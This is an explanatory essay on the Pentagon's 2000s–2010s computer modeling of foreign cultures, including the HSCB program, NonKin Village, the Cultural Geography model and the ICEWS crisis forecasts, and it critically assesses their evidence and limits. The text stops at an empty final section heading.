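# What US defense programs to model culture by computer learned, and why they ended

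## What were the Pentagon's cultural modeling programs, and why did they begin?

In the 2000s and early 2010s, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) paid for computer models of foreign societies. Officers and analysts hoped to use them to understand how a population in Iraq or Afghanistan saw its situation, forecast what it would do, and choose actions that would change its behavior. The largest program devoted to this work, the Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Program, ran from 2008 to 2013 and supported about 100 projects. The Pentagon also paid for a system to warn of political crises, an Army program that attached social scientists to military units, grants for university research, and work in the armed services' own laboratories.

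Most of this work centered on cultural models, which are computer models that represent a population's values, norms, identities or opinions to explain or forecast its behavior.

### Models, simulations and two kinds of checking

The Defense Science Board's *Understanding Human Dynamics* (2009), written by a task force of outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes a model as an abstraction of a real system, made up of variables and a pattern of influence that links them. A model of an occupied town might have variables for residents' trust in the police, the price of bread and the number of attacks, with rules for how a change in one affects the others. Once a programmer has written the rules as code, a computer can run them forward step by step, which is called a simulation.

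The task force gave several reasons to study people through simulation. Officials can test policies on a simulated population to see which do harm, when testing them on real people would be unethical. A computer can also simulate months in minutes, and it can model systems with too many interacting parts to solve as a set of equations.

A simulation produces an answer whether or not its rules are right, so the military asks for two checks. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation checks that the model represents the world well enough for its intended use. Suppose the designers of a simulated village want its residents to trust tribal elders more than district officials. Verification tests whether the simulated residents do, and validation tests whether residents of real villages do. The official wording in AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation*,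 a reference page on defense acquisition, ties validation to a model's intended uses, so a model may be good enough to train soldiers but too poor to forecast a riot.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2009), an instruction in force for most of the HSCB program's life, required models that supported the department's decisions to go through verification and validation throughout their lifecycles. The department reissued its rules for both in *DoDI 5000.61* (2024).

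### The demand for cultural knowledge

A commander who came back from Iraq with the 3rd Infantry Division said he had "great technical intelligence" about the "wrong enemy." He recalled that he had known the position of every enemy tank outside Tallil, but his soldiers instead had to fight men who charged on foot or in pickup trucks.

In *Anthropology and counterinsurgency*, McFate (2005) used testimony of this kind to explain why the Pentagon had suddenly started asking for cultural knowledge. McFate, an anthropologist then on a fellowship at the Office of Naval Research, argued that American technology, training and doctrine suited a war against a state with an army much like America's own. The enemy's culture hardly matters in such a war, but in an insurgency the insurgents live among civilians and the two sides compete for the population's acceptance. Overwhelming force can then create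 martyrs and recruits for the insurgents, and troops who do not understand the society often cannot tell friends from enemies. An Iraqi host offered one Army captain a sheikh's robes, and the captain did not know whether the gift was a courtesy or a bid for favors.

McFate blamed the ignorance on two changes after the Vietnam War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resolved never to fight an unconventional war again and prepared to fight Soviet tanks in Germany. Anthropologists, uneasy about their discipline's colonial past, stopped working with the military. By 2005 only one of the national defense universities had an anthropologist on its faculty. The Defense Science Board noted that as late as March 2008, the Pentagon's official dictionary defined "culture" only as man-made features of the terrain, such as roads, buildings and canals.

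Calls for change came from Congress and from within the Pentagon. In October 2003 Representative Ike Skelton wrote to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that a better grasp of Iraqi culture would have improved the plans for the war, and even more so the plans for the peace. What McFate called the Pentagon's first major conference on the social sciences since 1962 took place in November 2004. Its hosts were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, and the Office of Naval Research. The same year, under a legal mandate, the Pentagon opened a Defense Language Office. *Culture Research Landscape Throughout the United States Department of Defense*, a later study for that office by Glazer, Hamedani and colleagues, drew on interviews and survey answers from 48 people connected with military research on culture. More of them had entered the field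 around 2008 than at any other time, which suggests how new it was.

McFate gives strong evidence that American forces lacked cultural knowledge, but weaker evidence that having it would have changed how the war was fought, and the history she recounts gives a reason to doubt it. Gerald Hickey, an anthropologist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, spent years in Vietnam and knew its villages and highland tribes well. In 1967 he told a Pentagon audience that peace would have to come through accommodation among the country's political and religious groups. His listeners took this to mean that there would be no military victory, and dismissed it.

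The Pentagon had tried once before to turn social science into a predictive model. In 1964 the Special Operations Research Office, a center at American University in Washington, designed Project Camelot for the Army to find out whether researchers could build a "general social systems model" to predict and influence political change in developing countries. The researchers were to devise ways of assessing a country's potential for internal war, identify what its government could do to reduce that potential, and judge whether a system for gathering the necessary information was feasible. Chile was to be the first case. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung turned down an invitation to design a seminar and told colleagues about the project, while an anthropologist who had accepted an assignment in Chile concealed its military origin. When word got out, Chilean newspapers and legislators protested,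 and Chile's government complained to the US ambassador. After hearings in Congress, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled Camelot in 1965. In McFate's account, secrecy and the diplomatic dispute ended the project, so its cancellation left open whether such a model could work.

### The 2006 study

McFate wanted people who knew foreign societies, but the Pentagon's planners asked for something narrower. In their guidance for fiscal years 2008 to 2013, they told the department's research director to assess its work on *modeling* human social and cultural behavior, so the gaps reported in September 2006 were gaps in modeling. *Progress and Promise* (Boiney and Foster, 2013) describes the study in detail. It is an insider account, since Boiney and Foster wrote for the MITRE Corporation, which was the HSCB program's systems engineer.

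The research director convened a working group of scientists and research managers from across the department, the Central Intelligence Agency and four civilian departments. The group divided the field into six domains and 75 capability areas: 7 in generating data, 11 in managing data, 8 in theory, 21 in modeling, 21 in visualization and 7 in training. It then rated each area on whether current and planned projects gave it substantial and sustained support. It rated only 2 areas green, 14 yellow and 59 red. The red areas included all 18 concerned with data.

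The department had 58 projects under way, at a cost of $36 million in fiscal 2006. A large majority dealt with modeling, visualization or training, and very few produced the data or theory that such tools depend on. Many were quick responses to the two wars, such as mapping tools and software for intelligence and influence operations, and few of their results could be generalized, connected to existing systems or kept up to date. None of the modeling or technology work included a plan for transition, the Pentagon's word for handing a research product to a military user. The group also observed that most commercial tools in this area rested on theories and rules of thumb that nobody had shown to apply to military missions.

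These colors showed where the department was investing, so a red mark did not mean that researchers had tried something and failed. The working group included people from laboratories and agencies that paid for or carried out such research, and it recommended more of it, at about $70 million a year, or $420 million over six years.

The finding about data has some support from elsewhere, however. In 2009 the Defense Science Board task force reported that many tools existed but that the social and cultural data they needed were often lacking. Developers told its members that they spent at least as much time collecting and vetting data as building models and analyzing the results. The task force was not fully independent, since McFate and two MITRE executives sat on it, but the developers were describing their own work.

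### The HSCB Modeling Program

The Office of the Secretary of Defense created the program in fiscal 2008 as its main response to the study. Dylan Schmorrow, a Navy officer with a doctorate, managed it from start to finish. It had four goals:

1. to build a base of applied science, with general-purpose tools that would work across different military tasks;
2. to develop computational models for understanding and forecasting behavior, from national strategy down to the single unit in the field;
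3. to put those models into software that helps a staff compare possible courses of action;
4. to support transition, by fitting the software into existing military systems or building it so that many systems could use it.

The program covered applied research, technology development and prototypes. It left basic research to others.

Companies, many of them small, led just over half of the projects. Universities and government laboratories each led a little under a quarter, and federally funded research centers such as RAND and MITRE itself led the remaining 5 percent. Boiney and Foster also counted the disciplines in a sample of 38 teams. Computer science was the most common, followed by the physical sciences and engineering, then political science, psychology and sociology. Anthropology, whose absence McFate had lamented, was near the bottom.

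The projects only partly followed the 2006 diagnosis. Theory received much attention, but data, the area with only red marks, accounted for 15 percent of projects, and computational modeling was again a main focus. When money grew tight in fiscal 2012, the managers stopped funding training and visualization to concentrate on models and data.

From 2011 the program's leaders described the work as a cycle of four capabilities. *Understand* meant learning the social and cultural features of a place. One project, for example, surveyed religious and political attitudes in Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. *Detect* meant finding important signals in the data. *Forecast* meant tracking and predicting change. *Mitigate*, the most ambitious step, meant choosing actions to change the situation, carrying them out and measuring their effects, which then fed back into understanding. Only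 about a tenth of the projects fell under *mitigate*. It depended on success in the other three, and it required users to simulate several interdependent courses of action and account for uncertainty.

An early project shows what a finished tool was supposed to do. In its first newsletter, the HSCB Modeling Program (2009) described TASK-IO, which the company Soar Technology was developing for officers who plan influence operations. The user would build a simulated audience from a particular culture, try out a message or an action on it, see how its members perceived it and responded, and then try something else. The company's two examples were encouraging a neighborhood's civilians to report roadside bombs and persuading local police to wear their uniforms so that residents would see them as legitimate. The software combined theories of culture and cognition with marketing research on how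 consumers react to advertisements.

Military users also wanted answers to much larger questions. *Human, Social, Cultural Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Workshop I* (Hartley, 2008) reports on a July 2008 meeting of about 120 social scientists and military analysts at the National Defense University. They discussed questions such as where refugees would go, how a disease would spread, why people become insurgents and which reconstruction tasks should come first. The participants distinguished four things a model might offer: a firm prediction of an event, with a margin of error; the likelihoods of several outcomes; an exploration of what would happen if someone took a given action; or a better understanding of the situation. For this reason, they preferred the word "forecasting" to "predicting". The distinction matters for what came later because a claim to have improved an officer's understanding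 is far harder to refute than a firm prediction, which an analyst can score against events.

The participants also asked for guidelines on validation and warned that many social scientists thought it unethical to work for the Pentagon. At the program's technical meeting in February 2009, a MITRE speaker quoted the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong; but some are useful." The program's newsletter added that the task was to identify the circumstances in which a given model applied.

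### The programs around it

The HSCB program was one effort among many. The main ones, with their Cold War forerunner, were these:

| Dates | Program | Sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1965 | Project Camelot | Army | Test whether a general model of societies could predict and influence internal war |
| Before 2006 onward | Service laboratories | Army, Navy, Air Force | Mapping tools, training, and models for intelligence and influence operations |
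| By 2007 | Human Terrain System | Army | Attach social scientists to units in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| From October 2007 | Integrated Crisis Early Warning System | DARPA, later the HSCB program | Forecast instability in foreign countries |
| 2008–2013 | HSCB Modeling Program | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Build cultural models and pass them to military users |
| From 2008 | Minerva Initiative | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Pay for university research in the social sciences |

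The Human Terrain System came closest to what McFate had asked for, because it supplied mainly people and secondarily software. When the Defense Science Board task force examined the system, it was still a proof of concept and not yet a program of record (a military acquisition program with its own approved requirement and budget line). Minerva supplied the kind of basic research that the HSCB program left out.

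No one was in charge of all the programs. The task force sent a request for information around the department and received pages of entries, from village training games to tools for analyzing terrorist networks, many of them apparently duplicates. It found no guiding strategy and no person or office that could list everything under way. Its members thought this disorder was reasonable as a first response to two wars, but noted that the armed services were rebuilding abilities they had had in earlier conflicts, including Vietnam, and then let lapse.

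## How did the models represent a culture?

Before a program could simulate a village, someone had to decide which parts of its culture to write down, and in what form. Silverman, Pietrocola and colleagues (2011), in *Rich Socio-Cognitive Agents for Immersive Training Environments*, list four things that people often mean by culture:

- how people communicate, in words and gestures;
- the laws, religious rules and customs that bind them from outside;
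- the beliefs they hold, as individuals and as groups;
- their habits of thought, such as whether a deal begins with building trust or with drafting a contract.

The University of Pennsylvania team set out to model the last three. Other developers attempted less. Some stored a handful of beliefs for each tribe. Others stored none and looked for signs of people's attitudes in newspapers or satellite pictures.

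### A village of simulated people

The most elaborate designs were agent-based models, which simulate individuals and their interactions. Carley (2006), in *Social Behavioral Modeling*, explains that such models work from the bottom up. The programmer writes rules or equations for the individuals, who usually differ from one another, and the group's behavior depends on what they do and in what order. A top-down model starts with the whole group and infers its members' behavior. Some agent-based models had two to ten agents capable of intricate reasoning, while others had thousands or millions that did little more than meet and exchange resources.

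The Pennsylvania team's NonKin Village had a moderate number of agents, each with a lot to reason about. It was meant to replace the actors who played residents in the mock villages where American troops trained for Iraq and Afghanistan. The Marine Corps had built one such village in the California desert and staffed it with Iraqis. Software could in principle do the actors' job for less. In *Representing Humans Proves Problematic*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA, Harold Hawkins of the Office of Naval Research estimates that a detailed model of human behavior cost several million dollars, which cancelled out the savings on role players. The Pennsylvania team re-created the Marines' village with about 120 agents and invented an Afghan village, Baja, with about 50 agents in six families.

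The developers gave Baja a history. One of its two clans, the Noorzai, owns slightly more land than the other and grows poppies. When the Taliban banned the crop in 2000, the Noorzai turned against them and helped push them out, but the opium trade later brought the Noorzai and the Taliban back together. The clans still quarrel over land. The program stored grievances like these as offenses that one agent or group had committed against another, so the residents already held grudges when a trainee arrived.

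Each agent also had a tree of values with three main branches: goals (its needs for the day), standards (the conduct it approved of in itself and others), and preferences (its long-term hopes for the world). Every agent's tree had the same structure, and the developers represented differences in personality and culture by changing the numerical weights on the branches. For example, a pro-government villager and a committed Taliban fighter had the same list of values with different weights.

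On each turn of the simulation, an agent went through four steps:

1. It perceived the people and things around it and the actions that each one offered. A shop might offer a job, goods to buy or a target to attack. Market days, religious observances and the agent's sex affected which actions were open to it.
2. It updated its own condition, including hunger, fatigue, injuries, grievances and feelings toward others.
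3. For each possible action, it estimated how far the result would satisfy or violate each of its values, multiplied those estimates by the weights and added them up, allowing for the chance that the action would fail.
4. It took the action with the highest total.

An agent's need for food fell for a while after it ate. An agent under extreme stress skipped the calculation and either cowered or fled.

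An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the weights. Suppose a resident gives security a weight of 0.5, income 0.2 and respect for elders 0.3. Soldiers plan to raid the village for weapons and search an elder's house. The modeler estimates that the raid will change the resident's sense of security by +0.4, income by 0 and respect for elders by −0.8. The resident's support for the soldiers then moves by

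(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × −0.8) = −0.04.

A planner who trusted the model would call off the raid. Suppose, however, that another expert on the same village sets the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Support now moves by

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × −0.8) = +0.08,

and the planner would go ahead. If the weight on income stays at 0.2, the advice reverses once the weight on security passes about 0.53. It is hard to imagine an expert who could say with confidence that a villager's weight was 0.50 and not 0.54.

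The Pennsylvania team generally got its weights by questioning experts on the culture. It thought software might one day infer the weights from records of what real people had done, which would at least tie the numbers to behavior.

Residents of the same village also differ from one another. In the AFCEA article, Jean MacMillan, chief scientist at Aptima, points out that not all Sunni Muslims react to an event the same way, and that everyone has several loyalties. She says a model with only a few large groups would be too simple, but nobody can include every person, so her company modeled clusters of people. In the raid example, if half the village has the first set of weights and half the second, average support rises by 0.02. A planner who saw only the average would miss that the raid had turned half the village slightly against the soldiers.

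Most of the rules for how the agents thought and felt came from published psychology. The team collected findings about how a single factor, such as lack of sleep, changes a person's performance, and turned each into a small module that other researchers could replace. For emotions, it used a theory that people react to an event by judging it against their values. One number in the emotion module represented how fully an agent regarded another as human. When that number was zero, the agent's moral standards no longer applied to the other agent, so an agent that believed killing was wrong could still commit murder.

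The team recorded customs in a separate catalog of offenses, sorted into breaches of etiquette, such as eating with the left hand; violations of taboo, such as defiling a relic; theft or damage to property; and violence. One act could belong to several categories. Every agent in the village immediately perceived a trainee's offense, a simplification that left out how news travels. The agents' anger then faded at a rate that depended on each one's "grudge factor." An apology or the return of stolen goods could make it fade faster, and a serious offense required a formal apology and perhaps compensation under local custom.

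A trainee learned about the modeled culture mainly through conversation with the agents. The developers wrote a library of sentences and gave each one a rule for when an agent could use it. An agent could say that it was angry with the trainee only if its emotion module had registered anger, and how much it disclosed depended on its simulated comfort with the listener. When trainees entered a house, they took on the role of visitor, which determined what they could choose to say and do. Silverman and colleagues argue that a detailed inner model helps here, because it lets an agent explain its own grievances without the developers having to script every line.

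A layer of factions sat above the individuals. Each faction had leaders, followers and stocks of economic, military and political strength. Followers raised or lowered their commitment partly according to how closely their values matched the leader's, and a leader who strayed too far from those values lost recruits. The team reported that this layer recreated real leaders' and followers' choices between conflict and cooperation with more than 80 percent accuracy, averaged over three months, but warned that it could not predict what one leader would do on a given day.

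Silverman and colleagues wrote that there were "no mature scientific theories" about what to include in a model of a society or how the parts should fit together. Nobody had settled why some poor communities are content and others rebel, or which of many explanations of terrorism is right. The team therefore made the modules replaceable, so that researchers could try rival theories in the same village. This was more useful to researchers than to an officer who needed one answer. The team also put off the question of whether trainees learned anything useful from the village.

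### A city sorted into 48 types

The Army's Cultural Geography model worked on a larger scale, with simpler simulated people. An Army analysis center in Monterey, California, developed it to show how the actions of soldiers, officials and insurgents would change a population's opinions. *Analysis of Change in Population Stance on Infrastructure* (Valdez 2009), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes and tests an early version set in Amarah, a city in southern Iraq, in 2008.

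The developers divided the population by two age groups, two levels of education, four tribes and three political parties, which makes 48 combinations, or "stereotypes." The categories covered men only. The developers then gave each age group, level of education, tribe and party a short list of beliefs. Some of the entries, in paraphrase, were these:

| Group | Beliefs that the developers assigned |
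|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 29 | The government owes me a job with honor and power; violence is acceptable |
| Older men | Iraq should be sovereign; trade with Iran is acceptable; outsiders are unwelcome |
| Bani Lam tribe | Any method of gaining wealth is acceptable; violence is not; people must solve their own problems |
| Albu Durraji tribe | Violence is acceptable; outsiders are unwelcome; local government deserves support |
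| Al Suwaid tribe | Trade with Iran is acceptable |
| Dawa party | The central government deserves support; violence is unacceptable |

The developers drew these beliefs from Army doctrine, reports, accounts of important meetings and first-hand experience, not from a survey of Amarah. They chose the city because one of the project's two leaders could supply plenty of first-hand accounts. The table therefore records what Americans who had worked in or studied the area thought its people believed. Some entries conflict. For example, a young man in the Dawa party belongs to one group that accepts violence and another that rejects it, so the developers had to resolve the conflict when they set the numbers for his stereotype.

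The model used Bayesian belief networks to turn beliefs into opinions. These are diagrams of linked probabilities, in which new evidence about one item changes the probability of others. An agent's satisfaction with public services, for example, depended on three beliefs: whether coalition forces were improving services, whether the Iraqi government was doing so, and whether better services would improve life in the city. When an event was relevant to one of these beliefs, the program recalculated the agent's satisfaction.

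Two theories from the social sciences guided the design. The communication scholar Walter Fisher argued that people judge a new story by whether it is coherent and fits what they know from their own lives, and the developers used this idea to justify filtering events through each group's beliefs. They also used the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, in which a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, what others seem to expect, and how much control they feel they have. They used this theory to model whether an agent went to market or passed on news. Agents were more likely to talk to others similar to them in tribe, party and other traits, so news tended to spread among similar agents. Markets and other services worked as queues, where an agent waited for food or fuel and sometimes left without it.

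The output was how much each agent's opinions on security, elections and infrastructure changed over a simulated year. Valdez tested the infrastructure part by varying 16 rates at which the four tribes' markets could hand out food and fuel, raising or lowering each by up to half. Valdez ran 65 combinations of rates ten times each, for a total of 650 simulated years.

Tribe had the largest effect on the agents' opinions, followed by party, while the supply of food and fuel had little effect. Among agents of the Al Suwaid tribe, opinion of infrastructure rose by an average of 0.36 in two of the parties but fell by 0.08 in the Dawa party. A statistical summary of the runs, based mainly on tribe and party, accounted for 79 percent of the variation in opinion.

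This result is much better evidence of how the program worked than of whether tribal loyalty counted for more than public services in Iraq. The developers had already built tribe into the agents' beliefs, their choice of whom to talk to and the markets they used. The simulated city had only 105 agents, with four in the neighborhood where opinion fell most. The list of beliefs also doesn't explain why members of Dawa, who supposedly supported the central government, became less satisfied. Valdez presented the work as a preliminary test that helped find errors in the software, and wrote that the model was meant to give insight into the effects of actions, not to predict a population's responses.

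*Analysis of Cognitive Architecture in the Cultural Geography Model* examines a more complicated version, in which agents learned by trial and error, recognized familiar situations and trusted some neighbors more than others. It compares simple scenarios with and without trust to isolate the effect of trust. One aim was to simplify the model and make it easier to trace why an agent had acted as it did, which suggests that users found this tracing difficult.

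Lustick Consulting's Virtual Strategic Analysis and Forecasting Tool, or V-SAFT, modeled whole countries. According to Boiney and Foster, it used informed judgments to explore plausible futures under different circumstances, assumptions and policies. It was meant to let commanders follow the speed, scope and size of change in politically fragile societies.

### Tools for thinking about an audience

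Officers who planned leaflets and broadcasts needed a model of a particular audience more than one of a city. TASK-IO, the simulated audience that Soar Technology was building for them, was based on two theories. According to the HSCB Modeling Program's newsletter, the company took from cultural schema theory the idea that members of a culture share mental patterns for making sense of situations. A gift from a host, for instance, might fit a pattern for hospitality in one culture and for bribery in another. From appraisal theory, which NonKin Village also used, it took the idea that people judge an event by their needs, goals and expectations. The simulated audience interpreted a message through its schemas and reacted according to its appraisal. The theories were general, so the developers still had to find out which schemas a particular group of Iraqis or Afghans held.

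SAVANT, the Susceptibility and Vulnerability Analysis Network Tool, avoided that problem by not simulating the audience. Its users were analysts in the military's information support units, which try to persuade foreign populations. An analyst entered a chain of reasoning about why a population behaves as it does and what might change that behavior, with evidence for each step. The software laid out the reasoning as a model, let the analyst compare lines of persuasion, and helped check whether the argument was rigorous and supported by evidence. Boiney and Foster describe it as a way for analysts to work more thoroughly and quickly within the steps military doctrine already required.

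A program like this can expose a gap in an argument, but it cannot check whether a premise about the population is true. An analyst who wrongly believed that villagers obeyed a certain cleric would get a well-organized plan to win over the cleric. But the premise would appear on the screen, where a colleague who knew the village could object to it. In an agent-based model, the same mistake might be harder to notice because it could be one weight among hundreds.

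Other tools combined an analyst's judgment with simulation. A team of analysts used vmStrat, from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, to build a rough model of a conflict, then revised one part at a time and watched how the outcome changed under different assumptions. Planners using CADSIM, which the company Perceptronics Solutions began developing in 2012, described the hostile, neutral and friendly actors in an operation and outlined the choices open to each. The software then worked through the possible moves and countermoves and displayed the indirect effects of each plan.

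Developers also connected models to one another. In a war game at an Army analysis center, a planning tool combined a population's attitudes from the Cultural Geography model with the events of the game to predict which message would work best on each demographic group. The commander chose a message, the neighborhoods to target, and whether to use leaflets, radio or posters. The tool then printed a one-page schedule showing what to deliver, where, and when the supplies would be ready. The schedule relied partly on a developer's guess that a certain tribe accepted violence, but didn't identify it as a guess.

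### Attitudes read from text and satellite pictures

All of these models needed someone to supply the population's values. Another group of projects tried to infer attitudes from existing material, such as news reports, speeches and websites. Some of this work was used in statistical forecasts of political crises, which relied more on counting events than on representing a culture. Other projects tried to identify the opinions and beliefs themselves.

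Strategic Analysis Enterprises built software to judge the mood of groups from text, as a substitute for polls in places where pollsters lacked the time, staff or access. Boiney and Foster report that in tests on a random sample of texts from around the world, about 75 percent of the features it extracted were correct. That figure does not count the features it missed. Researchers at the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University analyzed the rhetoric of an insurgency's factions to measure how far they were drifting apart, and applied the method to Sunni insurgents in Iraq and Pashtun insurgents in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A team at Arizona State University studied 4,500 Islamist extremist texts and 7,500 stories to identify the basic plots that spread terrorist ideology. The team produced a method for recognizing fragments of those plots in new statements, and an index of how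 much traction a story was gaining.

Such methods are best suited to people who publish, such as an insurgent leader who leaves a long record of statements. A farmer in a remote valley may leave no record at all. Draper Laboratory tried satellite pictures for villages in such places.

Draper's researchers started with villages where people had answered a survey. They used software to extract each village's features from the images, such as the health of its crops, its roads, its access to water and how widely its buildings were scattered. A machine-learning program then looked for combinations of features that went with particular answers. One question asked whether anyone in the family had received a loan in the past 12 months. Answers tended toward "no" in villages with healthy crops, water and good roads, and toward "yes" in small, scattered villages with poorer crops. Once trained, the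 program could estimate a village's answers from its image alone.

Boiney and Foster report 70 to 80 percent accuracy across 76 survey-based indicators. The program was right 88 percent of the time about loans, 79 percent about whether villagers would volunteer for a community project, and 78 percent about whether they would look to the government or to local resources for protection.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were distributed. If people in 78 percent of the villages looked to local resources for protection, a program that always gave that answer would also be 78 percent accurate, without using the pictures at all. Boiney and Foster don't give this baseline. They also describe the loan result as a prediction of whether villagers will need loans in the coming year, although the survey asked about the year before. The program had matched pictures to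 existing answers, which is easier than forecasting.

The result for loans is still believable, because a poor harvest is visible from above and gives a family a reason to borrow. The link between a village's appearance and its trust in the government is less direct. If the local police chief started taking bribes, the villagers' answers might change within a week while the orchards and roads looked the same. The method could extend an expensive survey to villages that no pollster had reached, if they resembled the surveyed ones. It did not model why people held their attitudes, so it could not predict what would change them.

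### Characters and exercises for training

Training software had an easier task, because a simulated elder did not have to forecast what a real one would do.

The company Alelo made training games in which a soldier talks with computer-controlled characters. In one exercise the soldier's character meets a village elder with an interpreter's help, and the soldier decides from moment to moment what to say or do. The game used an account of the customs that matter for a particular job to produce the elder's replies. For the HSCB program, Alelo refined the ethnographic models and the artificial intelligence that governed such conversations. Boiney and Foster report that its characters were richer and more faithful than those of existing models, at a similar or lower cost. The companies Soar Technology and VCOM3D built reusable "cultural avatars" that displayed the nonverbal behavior of different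 cultures. A third project taught Marines the vocabulary and hand gestures they would need at checkpoints and when sorting casualties.

CultureGear, from the company 361 Interactive, taught soldiers how to observe an unfamiliar culture and did not model any one population. The developers asked soldiers and marines who had worked abroad which details they had noticed in a new place, where they had looked for information and how they had made decisions. They interviewed more than 300 people according to one passage in Boiney and Foster, and more than 400 according to another. Trainees used the software to examine their own biases, assess a cultural setting and compare their assessment with those of the experienced troops.

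The developers tested CultureGear on cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the Army's officer training program at universities. Cadets who had used the software noticed and interpreted important cultural cues in unfamiliar settings faster and more accurately than cadets who had not. This comparison makes the evidence stronger than that for most of the designs in this section, but Boiney and Foster do not report the number of cadets or the size of the difference. The comparison group also did not receive CultureGear's training, so the experiment does not show whether the software taught cadets more than other instruction would have, such as an afternoon with a sergeant who had just returned from Afghanistan.

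## How well did the forecasting systems forecast?

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) produced dated forecasts for named countries, so its developers could count the hits and misses. Most of the models described so far produced advice or insight that was hard to check against events.

In February 2007, DARPA asked industry for ideas for a system that would monitor, assess and forecast crises around the world and help officials decide where to spend money on containing them (Keller 2007, *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars*). Several companies led competing teams. That October, Lockheed Martin (2007) announced a first contract of $1.3 million for 15 months and promised that ICEWS would predict crises with more than 80 percent accuracy. The whole program received about $40 million for 2007 to 2011. In *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, Schrodt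 (2013), a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University who worked on Lockheed's team, calls it the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s.

The forecasts covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command, from Madagascar to New Zealand. They included China, India and Russia, and about half the world's people lived in them. For each country and month, ICEWS estimated the chance of five kinds of crisis:

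- rebellion, in which an organized opposition seeks autonomy or independence;
- insurgency, in which an organized opposition tries to overthrow the central government;
- ethnic or religious violence between groups, not aimed specifically at the government;
- domestic political crisis, such as a power struggle with disruptive strikes, short of rebellion or insurgency;
- international crisis, meaning conflict between states or tension that could lead to it.

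### From news stories to event data

ICEWS got its most current information from the news. Software turned the stories into event data, which are records of who did what to whom, when and where. Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, describes the work in roughly these steps:

1. Lockheed bought stories from a commercial archive, drawn from about 30 regional sources. The collection for 1997 to 2009 came to about 8 million stories and 26 million sentences.
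2. Filters removed irrelevant stories. Sports reports were a constant nuisance because national teams "battle" each other, and they made up as much as a third of the stories from quiet places such as Australia. Reports on anniversaries of the Second World War could look like new fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan.
3. Another filter dropped a story if its first 48 characters matched those of an earlier one.
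4. A program called TABARI searched the remaining sentences for entries in two dictionaries, one with about 20,000 political actors and the other with about 15,000 verb phrases. A match produced a record with a date, an actor, a target and a type of event.

The last step took six minutes for the whole collection. Building the dictionary of actors took far longer, because earlier projects had covered only a few regions and needed about 1,000 entries.

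The event-coding software made many mistakes. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reports that a revised program raised the share of events coded correctly from 50 percent to over 70 percent, compared with about 80 percent at best for people. The figures for the software came from informal checks by human graders.

A statistical model can tolerate some random error, but Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, points out that adding more newspapers can make the errors worse. Suppose ten newspapers report a bombing, and the software codes each report correctly 70 percent of the time. It will almost certainly code at least one report correctly, but it will also produce about three wrong events. The usual filter then keeps one event of each type per pair of actors per day, so it merges the seven correct records into one but keeps all three wrong ones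 if they are of different types. With a single newspaper, the software would have had a 70 percent chance of producing only the correct event.

### From events to a probability

A team at Duke University led by Michael Ward built some of Lockheed's statistical models. Its model for rebellion estimated the probability for a given country and month as

Pr(rebellion) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βⱼᴳ·G + βⱼᴼ·O + γ·Z).

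G is the number of hostile statements, such as threats and demands, that the government directed at the opposition, and O is the number that the opposition directed at the government. Z stands for the other inputs, including average income and the timing of elections. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and uses logit⁻¹ to turn the total into a probability. Apart from the timing of elections, the inputs were three months old, so the model could forecast three months ahead.

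The small j marks the group of countries a country belongs to. For rebellion, the team sorted countries by how many ethnic groups were excluded from political power: none, one or two, or at least three. Each group of countries had its own starting level, α, and its own weights on hostile statements, but the weights in γ were the same for all countries. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model.

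In countries with one or two excluded groups, the weight on the government's hostile statements was 0.17, so ten more statements multiplied the odds of rebellion by about 5.5. In countries with no excluded groups, the weight was −0.01, so ten more statements lowered the odds slightly. Ward and his colleagues took this as support for their theory that political quarrels turn violent mainly where some groups have no share of power.

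### Did the forecasts use culture?

The Duke team used different inputs for each kind of crisis:

| Crisis | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Rebellion | Hostile statements, excluded ethnic groups, elections, limits on the executive, income, rebellions nearby |
| Insurgency | Number of excluded groups and their share of the population, dissidents' attacks on the government, insurgencies nearby |
| Ethnic violence | Numbers of excluded and included groups, excluded share of the population, ethnic groups' attacks on the government, level of democracy, violence nearby |
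| Domestic crisis | Excluded groups, elections, limits on the executive, population, income, crises nearby |
| International crisis | Number of ethnic groups, level of democracy, population, domestic unrest, hostile statements, crises in politically similar countries |

None of the models' inputs measured what people value, believe or consider proper. Ethnicity came closest, but the models recorded only how many ethnic groups there were and whether they had a share of power. The insurgency model also gave each country its own starting level, which could reflect the country's culture but could equally reflect its mountains, its army or anything else the team had not measured.

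The full system was broader than Duke's part. Lockheed Martin's product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, describes forecasts that combine statistical and agent-based models. The program's list of papers, *ICEWS Publications*, includes several on a simulation of Thailand from Lustick Consulting, the company behind V-SAFT. That simulation drew on theories of political loyalty and of how social divisions overlap, so it was much closer to a cultural model than Duke's part was. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, 2012) reports that ICEWS did best when it combined several models, but does not say how much the simulation contributed.

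Forecasters may not have needed much detail of any kind. Schrodt describes a project, which he declined to name, that by 2015 had compared models built on event data with models built on slow-changing facts about countries. The two performed about equally well, and combining the data added little or nothing. Either kind of data can distinguish an unstable country like Somalia from a stable one like Switzerland.

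### What the scores measured

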